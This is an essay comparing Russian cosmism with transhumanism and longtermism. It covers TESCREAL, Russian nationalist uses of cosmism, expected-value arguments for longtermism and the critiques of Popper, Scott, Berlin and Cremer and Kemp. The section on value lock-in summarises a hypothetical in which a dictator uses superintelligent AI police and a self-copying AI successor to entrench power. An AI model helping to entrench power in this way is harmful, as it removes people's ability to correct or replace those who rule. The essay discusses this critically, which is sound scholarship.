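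Nick Bostrom's "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) does not mention or cite Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Bogdanov or Vernadsky. It does discuss Teilhard and the American physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that life could process an infinite amount of information as the universe collapsed. Bostrom writes that their ideas might appeal to people who like to mix mysticism with science, but that they "have not caught on" among transhumanists. The philosopher Eric Steinhart disagreed in 2008, arguing that Teilhard deserved more attention.

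This omission is not conclusive, since people can absorb an idea without knowing where it came from, but it fits the dates. English readers could find little of Fedorov's own writing until a translated selection appeared in 1990, two years after Max More began publishing *Extropy*, the main journal of the early movement. If cosmism had been an important source, somebody in the movement's long email discussions of the 1990s should have been able to tell Bostrom.

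In Bostrom's history of transhumanism, the Soviet Union influenced the movement mainly as a warning. He thinks that Nazi eugenics and Stalin's tyranny discredited the idea of building a better world through a "centrally imposed vision". Optimists then turned to science and technology, and transhumanists put much more weight on individual choice.

### Goertzel's cosmism

Ben Goertzel is the clearest exception to the general silence about the cosmists. He co-edited the 2007 book that helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he described cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe. He noted that Tsiolkovsky and other Russians had used the name before him, and that their views were similar enough to his for the name to fit.

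The manifesto includes ten "Cosmist Convictions", written mostly by Giulio Prisco, an Italian writer on transhumanism. They predict that people will merge with technology, build conscious machines, spread to the stars and eventually engineer space and time. Science would then achieve most of what religions promise, and people might bring back the dead by copying them from the past. Prisco credits Fedorov with being among the first to propose resurrection by technology.

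This shows that the cosmists had some influence, but not much. Goertzel says where the name came from, and Prisco honours Fedorov as a predecessor, but that does not quite mean he learned the idea from Fedorov. By 2010 Western writers such as Tipler had been discussing technological resurrection for years. The ethics also changed, because Fedorov thought everyone had a duty to their ancestors to help raise the dead, while in Goertzel's version resurrection is one of many wonderful things that advanced beings may choose to do. A person could accept all ten convictions without accepting any duty to their ancestors.

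### The ancestors longtermists claim

Longtermists usually trace their central idea to British moral philosophy and economics. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". The only difference he allowed was that our effects on later people are less certain.

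In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called it "ethically indefensible" to count later people's enjoyment for less just because it came later, and concluded that a nation should save far more than anyone would normally suggest. This is close to the opposite of Fedorov's position. Ramsey asked the living to give up a great deal for their better-off descendants, and Fedorov thought such sacrifice made progress unjust.

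Parfit's argument about extinction and Sagan's estimate of the lives at stake followed in the 1980s. The philosopher John Leslie added a reason to think extinction might be near. Ćirković explains the reasoning in *Forecast for the Next Eon* with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. If a ball drawn at random from one of the urns is number 7, it almost certainly came from the urn with ten.

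The same reasoning can be applied to people instead of balls, numbered in order of birth. Someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth. Suppose that humanity will either die out after 100 billion births or spread through the Galaxy and reach a billion billion. A birth number of about 60 billion is ten million times more likely if the total is 100 billion. Even someone who had given early extinction a one-in-a-million chance should then raise that to about 91 percent.

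Most philosophers think the argument is flawed, though they disagree about why. One reply is that a person is ten million times more likely to be born at all if humanity has the longer future, which exactly cancels the effect. The argument has no Russian source. The British physicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and Leslie developed it. It involves the dead only as part of a count of everyone born so far.

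Ćirković provides one small link to Soviet work. He suggested that an intelligent civilization would try to have as many conscious moments as possible over its whole history, and he used Kardashev's scale to discuss how much energy it could command. A version of the paper appeared in a transhumanist journal in 2002. The next year, Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which became a founding text of longtermism, cited it for an estimate that each century of delay in settling our part of the universe loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives. However, Ćirković based that figure on the physics of entropy, and it depends little on Kardashev's scale.

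Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea of human extinction, helps explain why longtermism's worry about extinction did not come from the cosmists. Moynihan separates extinction from the religious idea of the apocalypse, which completes a story and gives it a meaning. Extinction leaves nobody for whom anything could have a meaning. He argues that people were slow to grasp this because they assumed the universe was full of other minds, or that nature would replace whatever it lost. He does include Russians, including Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, whose story "The Last Suicide" (1844) has a starving, overcrowded humanity blow up the planet.

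Tsiolkovsky worried about asteroids and the death of the Sun, but he also held the older assumption that Moynihan describes. He believed that perfect beings already occupied countless planets, and in such a universe the loss of one troubled species would hardly matter. The longtermist case for preventing extinction is strongest if humanity may be the only intelligent species within reach. Among the Soviet thinkers, Shklovsky in his later years came much closer to that view than any cosmist did.

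### TESCREAL

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced these movements to a different origin. They grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Extropianism was More's version of transhumanism, and singularitarians expect self-improving machines to overtake humanity. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways of helping others.

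In their paper, Gebru and Torres ask why companies want to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind this goal to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition" of the twentieth century. The cosmism in the acronym is Goertzel's. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres mentions that cosmism goes back to the Russians but says that they were concerned with its modern form. If Gebru and Torres are right, the values behind Silicon Valley's pursuit of AGI come mainly from Francis Galton rather than Fedorov, though the acronym may suggest otherwise to a casual reader.

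Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper distinguishes the older eugenics from a newer one, whose supporters hope to improve people directly through genetic engineering and other technology. It argues that all seven movements have roots in transhumanism and share members, visions of both paradise and catastrophe, discriminatory attitudes, and very rich supporters.

Torres has strong evidence that the movements share members. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres gives the example of Bostrom, who took part in the transhumanist and extropian movements and helped found longtermism, and whose institute shared offices with a leading effective altruist organization. The article also reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres knows longtermism from the inside, having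 been a longtermist for years.

The link between eugenics and early transhumanism is also well established. Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Bell and Taillandier, who have no part in the dispute, quote Haldane's hope of preventing the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population, though Haldane attacked the racial theories of the Nazis and of many other eugenicists. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks counted among them the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than others, although he thought genetic engineering would arrive long before this mattered. In 2023 he apologized for a racist email he had sent to the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

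It is much harder to show that longtermism inherited its values from eugenics. Sidgwick's claim that happiness counts equally whenever it occurs does not concern heredity, and it applies to a disabled child born in 2300 as much as to anyone else. Transhumanists also reply that they want individuals to choose, whereas eugenicists wanted states to compel people. Torres doubts that this difference would last and thinks that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That could happen if, for instance, employers or insurers began to expect parents to select their embryos. The history of eugenics can make this prediction more plausible but cannot prove it.

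Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label TESCREAL has some use. Andreessen wants to build AI as fast as possible, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop, yet both believe that AI will shape the whole future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider needs to know these shared assumptions to follow their argument. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

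Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone, and hardly at all about philosophy. This overstates the case. Two people could agree that a project would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million and still disagree about whether it is worth more than malaria nets, because only one of them counts trillions of people who may never be born.

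The sociologist James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh object from the political left that the acronym is a kind of conspiracy theory. They want socialists to develop a futurism of their own, an idea they also discussed in *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast. Hughes is not neutral, since he became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association in 2001. But the historical record partly supports him, because Haldane and Bernal were socialists and the movement's centre moved to liberalism only after the Second World War.

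Another reply, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, applies the critics' method to the critics, tracing their language to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if this is correct, it does not answer the critics, because a belief can have a bad or surprising origin and still be true. The same applies to the beliefs of transhumanists.

### Cosmism against transhumanism

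Russian nationalists claim the cosmists' legacy most loudly today, and they present it as an answer to Western transhumanism. Their organization is the Izborsky Club, a group of about fifty writers, academics, clerics, politicians and former officers led by Alexander Prokhanov. According to The Conversation, conservatives founded the club in 2012, and the presidential administration has partly funded it.

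Russian officials were interested in cosmism before the club existed. Alexei Savin, a general who ran a secret unit studying the military use of paranormal phenomena, drew on Vernadsky to devise a science he called "noocosmology". In 1994 a deputy secretary of the Security Council, Vladimir Rubanov, proposed cosmism as a basis for Russia's national identity. The political scientist Juliette Faure, whose book *The Rise of the Russian Hawks* appeared in 2025, has traced the ideas of Prokhanov's circle from the late Soviet period to Putin's government.

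In November 2020, the club devoted an issue of its journal to contrasting cosmism with transhumanism. Its writers describe transhumanism as an attempt to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines, and cosmism as a quest to make humanity more spiritual, which takes the biblical promise of resurrection literally. The Conversation reports that they call their position "technocratic traditionalism" and want an authoritarian state to lead technological modernization, as Stalin's did, while defending Orthodox values. They also apply the term "transhumanism" very loosely, to Musk, feminism, globalization and sustainable development.

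The cosmists' influence on the Izborsk Club is documented, since the club's writers name their sources. On some points they have a better claim to Fedorov than his Californian admirers, because he was devoutly Orthodox, supported autocracy and thought that people had to achieve immortality together. But he wanted all of humanity to take part, and armies to fight droughts instead of one another. That is hard to reconcile with the strategic bomber that has been named "Izborsk" in the club's honour since 2014.

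Prokhanov's attempt to link the Bolsheviks to the cosmists is much weaker. He speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism" and claims that Lenin's plans for industry came from the cosmists. Lenin had no known interest in Fedorov, and he fell out with Bogdanov. Gelland quotes a passage in which Trotsky attacks "cosmism" as a flight from the problems of the Earth, but Trotsky was writing about revolutionary poets. Prokhanov's claim is useful to the club mainly because it joins tsarist Russia and the Soviet Union in a continuous national story.

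Cosmist language has reached high office, but its effect on policy is unclear. In 2019 Prokhanov showed a film about the "Russian dream" in the Duma, the lower house of parliament. That year Valery Zorkin, the president of the Constitutional Court, quoted Arseny Gulyga, the co-editor of the 1982 edition of Fedorov, and spoke of "universal salvation". The reviewer for Georgetown CERES regards cosmism as a metaphysical justification for the war in Ukraine. As a sign of its influence, he points to a ceremony in 2023 at which Putin watched the Russian, Soviet and imperial flags rise together, as if to reunite fathers and sons. But the ceremony can be explained without Fedorov, since governments have many reasons to honour their predecessors.

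Two remarks Putin made in 2025 are closer to what the club condemns as transhumanism than to Fedorov. In April he told students in Moscow that Musk's passion for Mars reminded him of Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the Soviet space program. In September he talked to Xi Jinping about replacing organs to live longer, without mentioning Fedorov's goal of resurrecting the dead. In July 2026 Prokhanov was still using Vernadsky's noosphere to promise a Russian victory.

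## Assumptions longtermists share with the cosmists

Longtermists seem to have taken almost nothing directly from the cosmists, but both groups assume that the future can hold far more value than the present, that humanity is at a turning point, that human nature may change, that death is a problem to solve, and that reason can steer civilization. The cosmists mostly treated these as truths about humanity's destiny, whereas longtermists treat them as estimates in a calculation.

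### The longtermist argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Future people count. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, write that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.
2. There may be very many future people.
3. Some things people do now can predictably affect how those lives go, or whether they happen at all.
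4. So the long-run future deserves great weight in present decisions.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) puts numbers on this using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If humanity lasts another million years, with 10 billion people born each century, there will be 100 trillion future lives. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $1 billion spent on nets saves 250,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century at 0.1 percent or more, and they think $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 percent of that risk. The spending would then lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Multiplied by 100 trillion lives, that is worth a billion lives, or 4,000 times as many as the nets save.

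They repeat the calculation for other dangers and for larger futures. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by each $100:

| Spending | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
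| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety is the only long-term project that does more good per dollar than malaria nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the figures for AI safety. Few people worked on AI safety when they wrote in 2021, so another dollar probably achieves less now.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism," Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, because there is some chance that people will settle other stars or create conscious machines. At that number, every project they compare with bed nets saves far more expected lives per dollar. A $1 billion project would do better than the nets if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in four billion billion. No evidence could show that a project fails to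 do that, so on this estimate the argument is almost as hard to test as a belief in destiny. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide the outcome. The smallest estimate they consider avoids most of the problem, but the case then depends on guesses about AI.

Another objection is that the effects of most actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is often true but point to "persistent states", conditions that the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Relying on such states limits how much the argument can support, and Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns only a small set of risks and choices.

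The blogger vmasrani (2020) complained in *Against longtermism*, a response to an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, that strong longtermists would ignore whatever happens in the next 100 to 1,000 years. The 2021 version compares only options that do no net harm in the near future. This rules out starving people today for the sake of their descendants, but not moving money from bed nets to AI safety, because Greaves and MacAskill measure harm against wasting the money. Fedorov's complaint that progress uses earlier generations for the benefit of later ones would therefore still partly apply.

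### Filling the universe with happy people

Tsiolkovsky expected people living around the Sun to outnumber the Earth's inhabitants a billionfold. With about two billion people alive around 1930, that comes to 2 × 10¹⁸ people. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate that the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives a century. Tsiolkovsky and the two philosophers all mention that the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. This probably explains why the figures are so close, and anyone could use it to reach such a number without reading Tsiolkovsky.

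In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made a similar calculation for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom estimates that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds.

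Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed in developing technology, even though delaying space settlement means fewer good lives. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled universe would last one billion years, then raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million extra years of it. People today could speed up settlement by decades at most, so for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction matters more.

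Tsiolkovsky worried about extinction but did not give it this importance, because he thought advanced life already filled the universe. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan traces such beliefs to the principle of plenitude, the idea that whatever can happen does happen, again and again. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that no kind of creature has a last member and that other worlds must have their own peoples. On this view, little depends on what people do here, because everything worth achieving has already happened somewhere.

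Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whether other civilizations exist. He chose one supercluster partly because, in a larger region, he could be less certain that no other civilization would arrive first. If others would fill the same stars with equally good lives, human extinction would waste very little. Tsiolkovsky and Bostrom thus differ partly over whether such civilizations exist, which astronomers have not yet established.

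Both also assume that the lives would be good. Tsiolkovsky expected perfect beings to remove suffering, and Bostrom reasons that any civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably make life at least worth living. But a civilization able to do this may not do it. Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would split into many species with different cultures and religions, fight one another endlessly and create enormous suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, traces aggression to natural selection and predicts that beings who design their own successors will mostly leave it behind. This seems too hopeful, since the reply grants that clashing goals and ideologies could also cause conflict. The reply is more convincing about the near future, because a colony on Mars would not obviously be more dangerous than the rivalries people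 already have on Earth.

### A turning point

Vernadsky thought humanity was entering a new geological era in his own lifetime. Greaves and MacAskill similarly compare humanity to an imprudent teenager whose early decisions will affect the rest of their life. But Vernadsky expected the change to turn out well, while longtermists think it could turn out well or badly.

One of longtermists' main fears is value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future for an extremely long time. Greaves and MacAskill describe how a dictator might do this with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. AI police could stop rebellions, and an AI army would have no generals to lead a coup. Before dying, the dictator could hand power to an AI with the same goals, which would not age and could copy itself as easily as people copy software.

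In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the chance that civilization will eventually lock in its values at more than 80 percent, and the chance that it will do so within the century at more than 10 percent. Jonathan Ratcliffe, who compares cosmism with longtermism in his Latecomer essay *Uncommon Tasks*, notes that MacAskill does not explain how he calculated these odds. Ratcliffe also doubts that anyone can predict which values will last. Christianity has survived for two thousand years by continually producing new and very different versions of itself. If its history were rerun, the Quakers, whose campaign against slavery MacAskill admires, would probably not appear.

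Ratcliffe's example shows that beliefs can change even as they last. It is weaker evidence about the future, because no church could watch every believer or copy the mind of its founder. MacAskill therefore only has to show that new technology could make values last, not that they usually do.

More recently, MacAskill (2025) has tried to explain how lock-in might happen. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of secure power turns into a longer one. For example, a world government might need only ten years of safety to develop the surveillance that would keep it safe for a hundred, and then use those hundred years to develop something even better.

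The Biocosmists were also sure that they lived at a turning point, and in 1922 they expected the Revolution to take up immortality and space travel at once. Their mistake is a reason to base the claim of living at a turning point on particular technologies and to give it up if those technologies do not work as expected, though it does not show that MacAskill is also wrong.

### Remaking human nature

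The cosmists hoped to improve human beings and thought they knew what would count as an improvement. Fedorov wanted people to build their own organs, and Tsiolkovsky wanted to breed people for intelligence, beauty and happiness. In the forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill also thinks that people may be able to design new beings and alter themselves within our lifetimes. But he lists these abilities among the mechanisms that could lock in the course of the future, alongside global concentration of power, space settlement and AI-enforced institutions. If parents could make their children permanently loyal to a party, the party would not need to persuade anyone again.

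Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants, biological or not, with at least the moral status of people today. In the estimates they use, including conscious machines raises the number of future lives on Earth from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸, and in the Milky Way from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵. The larger numbers are correct only if machines can feel. Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories of mind support this, but the question remains open. Tsiolkovsky's sums depended on a much less plausible theory, that all matter feels to some degree.

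If future beings are very different from us, we might not think their lives good. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter argues that the future is therefore neutral in expectation, with its good and bad possibilities cancelling out. If so, multiplying the number of people by a trillion would add no expected value. The conclusion does not quite follow, because beings could differ greatly from us and still be happy. But the argument is a serious challenge to anyone who values the future by counting lives without asking what those lives would be like. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left bad futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them unimportant.

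### The dragon and the dead

In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) represents ageing as a dragon that a kingdom must feed with people every evening, eventually 100,000 of them. The king builds railways to deliver the victims, and his adviser on morality explains that being eaten fulfils human nature. Scientists eventually propose a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales, and twelve years later they kill it. Bostrom argues that people have made excuses for ageing because they could do nothing about it, and that these excuses now delay urgent research. He estimates that finding a cure one year later would lead to more deaths than Canada has people.

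Fedorov would have agreed with much of this. He too complained that people accept death as inevitable without having properly studied it. But in the fable, a small boy cries that he wants his grandmother back, and as an adult he tells the king he hadn't realized this was impossible. The kingdom rings its bells for the dead until midnight and then celebrates. Fedorov would have seen killing the dragon as only the beginning, because he thought the dead should be brought back, as the boy had asked.

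Bostrom, like Fedorov, expected that a society without death would have to change, and he mentions that people might need to have fewer children or settle space. But he doesn't discuss one benefit of the dragon, which represents ageing in his fable. By law even the king must eventually be fed to it, so killing it would allow a bad king to rule forever. The fable avoids this problem because its king learns from his mistakes. MacAskill counts "the first immortal beings" among the developments that could fix the future's course, so longtermists have a reason to fear the end of ageing as well as to want it.

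The king also has to choose between speed and safety. A week before the planned launch, his chief scientist reports that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would delay the project by about four years, during which the dragon would eat about 146 million. The king orders another week of checks. By these numbers he is right if the checks reduce the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

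### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone. The launch increases life expectancy if

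(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

This result is about averages, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he also tries a formula in which each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. His typical value for this effect lowers the limit in the simple calculation above only to about 93 percent. The limit is so high mostly because he assumes that a successful launch would give people more than a thousand extra years, and someone who doubts that should accept much less risk.

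Waiting can also make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by 5 percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, so waiting makes sense. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about nine years, after which the launch would still have a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should build the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

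In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls such arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. The 2026 calculation considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom predicted in 2003 that this restriction would favour speed, because people alive now need the technology before they die. But if all possible future lives count, a 19 percent chance of extinction is appalling, and waiting thousands of years to reduce it would be worthwhile. In a forum discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom appears to have told a critic that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a better one.

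Bostrom remarks in the 2026 paper that most people are already dead, and in 2003 he thought that present actions could do little or nothing for them. If Fedorov were right that the dead can return, someone who died during a long delay could be raised afterwards, so waiting would do little harm, while extinction would leave nobody to raise the dead. Fedorov's premises therefore support great caution about extinction, though he did not draw this conclusion himself.

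Fedorov wanted to resurrect particular people, whom strangers could not replace. Longtermists usually cannot name anyone they owe a duty to, because almost any large decision affects which people will exist by changing who meets whom and which children they have. The longtermist case for preventing extinction is that there should be many good lives, whoever lives them. Critics reply that nobody suffers by never being born. This objection does not apply to Fedorov, since the people he wanted to help once existed, but he cannot show that anyone is able to help them.

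### Reasoning about the destination

Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky thought they already knew what the best future would be, so the remaining task was to reach it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, doubts that anyone knows this yet. He thinks the best possible future is a narrow target that people could easily miss even if they survive.

Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, but its future if it survives would be only a tenth as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while making the future three times as good would raise it to 24 percent. MacAskill therefore wants longtermists to work on improving the future as well as on preventing extinction. These numbers are only an illustration, and someone who thinks survivors will probably create a good world should still put preventing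 extinction first.

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what a good society is. Only afterwards would it do anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. In January 2026 MacAskill described a more general goal, viatopia, a society well placed to reach an excellent future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Ratcliffe suggests that MacAskill would see Fedorov's common task as the kind of idea to avoid locking in. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill worried about fixing in place errors that people cannot yet see.

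The cosmists would have benefited from this modesty. Tsiolkovsky, for example, could not see that he was wrong to believe the "lowest races" should die out, and it would have been a disaster if he had made that belief permanent. But the long reflection would require somebody to stop impatient groups from leaving for the stars for hundreds of years, and a government strong enough to do that might lock in its own values. People might also still disagree at the end, or agree on something terrible.

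They would also have to decide whether the reflection was worth the delay. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, a delay of 500 years would do no more harm than raising the risk of extinction by a twenty-thousandth of a percentage point. But unless medicine could stop ageing first, people alive today would die before the reflection ended, losing the longer life that the patient in Bostrom's 2026 analogy hopes to gain from surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so even at today's rate, about 31 billion would die within the 500 years.

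## What macrostrategy can learn from the Soviet failures

Longtermists sometimes ask people alive now to give up a great deal for the sake of a much larger future. Soviet leaders asked for this too, and several critics think that their record should worry anyone who does macrostrategy. The critics' argument is roughly this:

1. Soviet programs that justified present sacrifice by a great future, under central direction and without open criticism, did enormous harm.
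2. Those features caused much of the harm.
3. Some longtermist proposals have the same features.
4. So those proposals risk similar harm.

The harm is not in dispute. The worst case was collectivization, which began in earnest in 1929. The government forced peasants to give their land and animals to collective farms, and took their grain to feed the industrial cities and pay for foreign machinery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts the deaths at some 10 million, and even the lower estimates exceed 5 million. The argument depends on what caused such disasters and how much longtermist proposals resemble them.

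### Popper, Scott and Berlin

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper, writing around the time of the Second World War, distinguished two ways of reforming a society. A utopian engineer draws up a blueprint for the whole society and remodels everything to fit it. A piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time to deal with a particular evil, such as unemployment, and adjusts the change based on its results.

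Popper thought that utopian engineering leads to tyranny even if the engineers mean well. Nobody understands a society well enough to foresee the effects of changing all of it at once, so the planners keep having to improvise. People also fail to behave as the blueprint requires, so the planners try to change them. This takes enormous power, and rulers with that much power tend to silence their critics, so they stop hearing that the plan is failing.

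This distinction is harder to apply than it looks. When he wrote these books, Popper regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, partly because he thought the Russian Revolution had been a step forward. Most of his readers would now call the five-year plans a textbook case of utopian engineering. People who sympathize with a program's aims may therefore be bad at telling whether it is piecemeal or utopian.

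James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that an ambitious plan becomes a full disaster only when four conditions are present. Officials make nature and society "legible", meaning simple enough to count and control; leaders have a "high-modernist" confidence that science can redesign both; the state is authoritarian enough to impose the design; and society is too weak to resist. The tree-planting campaign of 1948 met all four. Officials reduced the steppe to a target in hectares, trusted one method for every site, and forbade newspapers to criticize it, and the peasants who did the planting had just lived through a famine.

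In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer steps they can undo, expect surprises, and leave room for the ingenuity of the people who will live with the results. The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, read the book as the last stage of the Austrian economists' fight against central planning. But Scott also had reservations about markets, as Angry Bear's *Book Review and Analysis* (2025) points out, and he found high modernism on the political right as well as the left.

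Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas who was born in Riga and saw the Russian Revolution as a child, objected to the sacrifice itself. He argued that people cannot have everything they want, even in theory, because goods such as liberty and equality conflict. He therefore thought that anyone who believes in one perfect society will end up coercing those who want something else. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994), he warned that such idealists go on breaking eggs although "the omelette is not in sight".

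Berlin took much of this from Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian exile. Philosophy Break quotes Herzen asking whether the living should be caryatids, the carved women who hold up ancient buildings, supporting a floor for others to dance on. Fedorov made nearly the same complaint about progress, but he wanted to repay the people who had already suffered. Berlin wanted to stop adding to their number, because the sacrifice is certain and the ideal might never be achieved.

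A longtermist can reply that expected value already allows for this, since an unlikely benefit counts for less, but that leads back to the problem of fanaticism. They can also reply that no sacrifice is necessary. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, suggests that for many people the best way to improve the long-term future may be to improve the world today. If so, Berlin's objection no longer applies, but longtermism gives those people little new advice. Greaves and MacAskill's figures put AI safety far ahead of malaria nets, which implies that improving the long-term future and improving the present can conflict.

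### Whether concern for the future did the damage

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares Scott's four conditions to a list of causes of wildfires: too much brush, a long dry season, strong winds and "a committed arsonist". The arsonist stands for dictatorship, which on this view caused most of the damage.

Tsiolkovsky cared about a far larger future than any Soviet minister did, and for its sake he wanted whole peoples to die out, but he had no power to bring this about. The officials who drained the Aral Sea had power and wanted cotton within a few years. Giving any weight to the people who would be living on its shores in 2000 would have given them a strong reason to keep the sea, so their mistake was partly that they cared too little about the long run.

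An appeal to the future can make a dictatorship worse, because it gives officials an excuse to continue and other people a reason to put up with it. In a speech of February 1931, Stalin defended the pace of industrialization by saying that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or be crushed. He was appealing to survival, much as people who warn of extinction do. Germany did invade ten years later, so the danger was real, but that does not show that the government had to starve the peasants to meet it.

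The arsonist comparison also has an implication its author may not have intended. People can clear brush from a forest without knowing who might set fire to it, and similarly, someone who designs a powerful institution cannot choose who will run it in thirty years. If dictatorship was the main cause of the Soviet disasters, that is a reason to examine any proposal that would make a dictatorship easier to establish, whatever its supporters intend.

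### The critics of existential-risk research

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the most detailed case of this kind. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They call the field's dominant approach "techno-utopian". It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever has it.

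Cremer and Kemp object that these values are built into the definition of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, and that a small field with very rich funders should not settle the matter for everyone else.

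Cremer and Kemp worry most about "response risk", the risk that a response to a danger will itself do harm. Governments often take new powers in an emergency and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear launch. If governments can take such powers to guard against terrorism or war, they could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything.

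Their main example is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which imagines inventions that would by default destroy civilization, such as a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home. Bostrom argued that surviving such an invention might require police who can watch everyone in real time. He described "freedom tags", fitted with cameras and microphones, that every citizen would wear.

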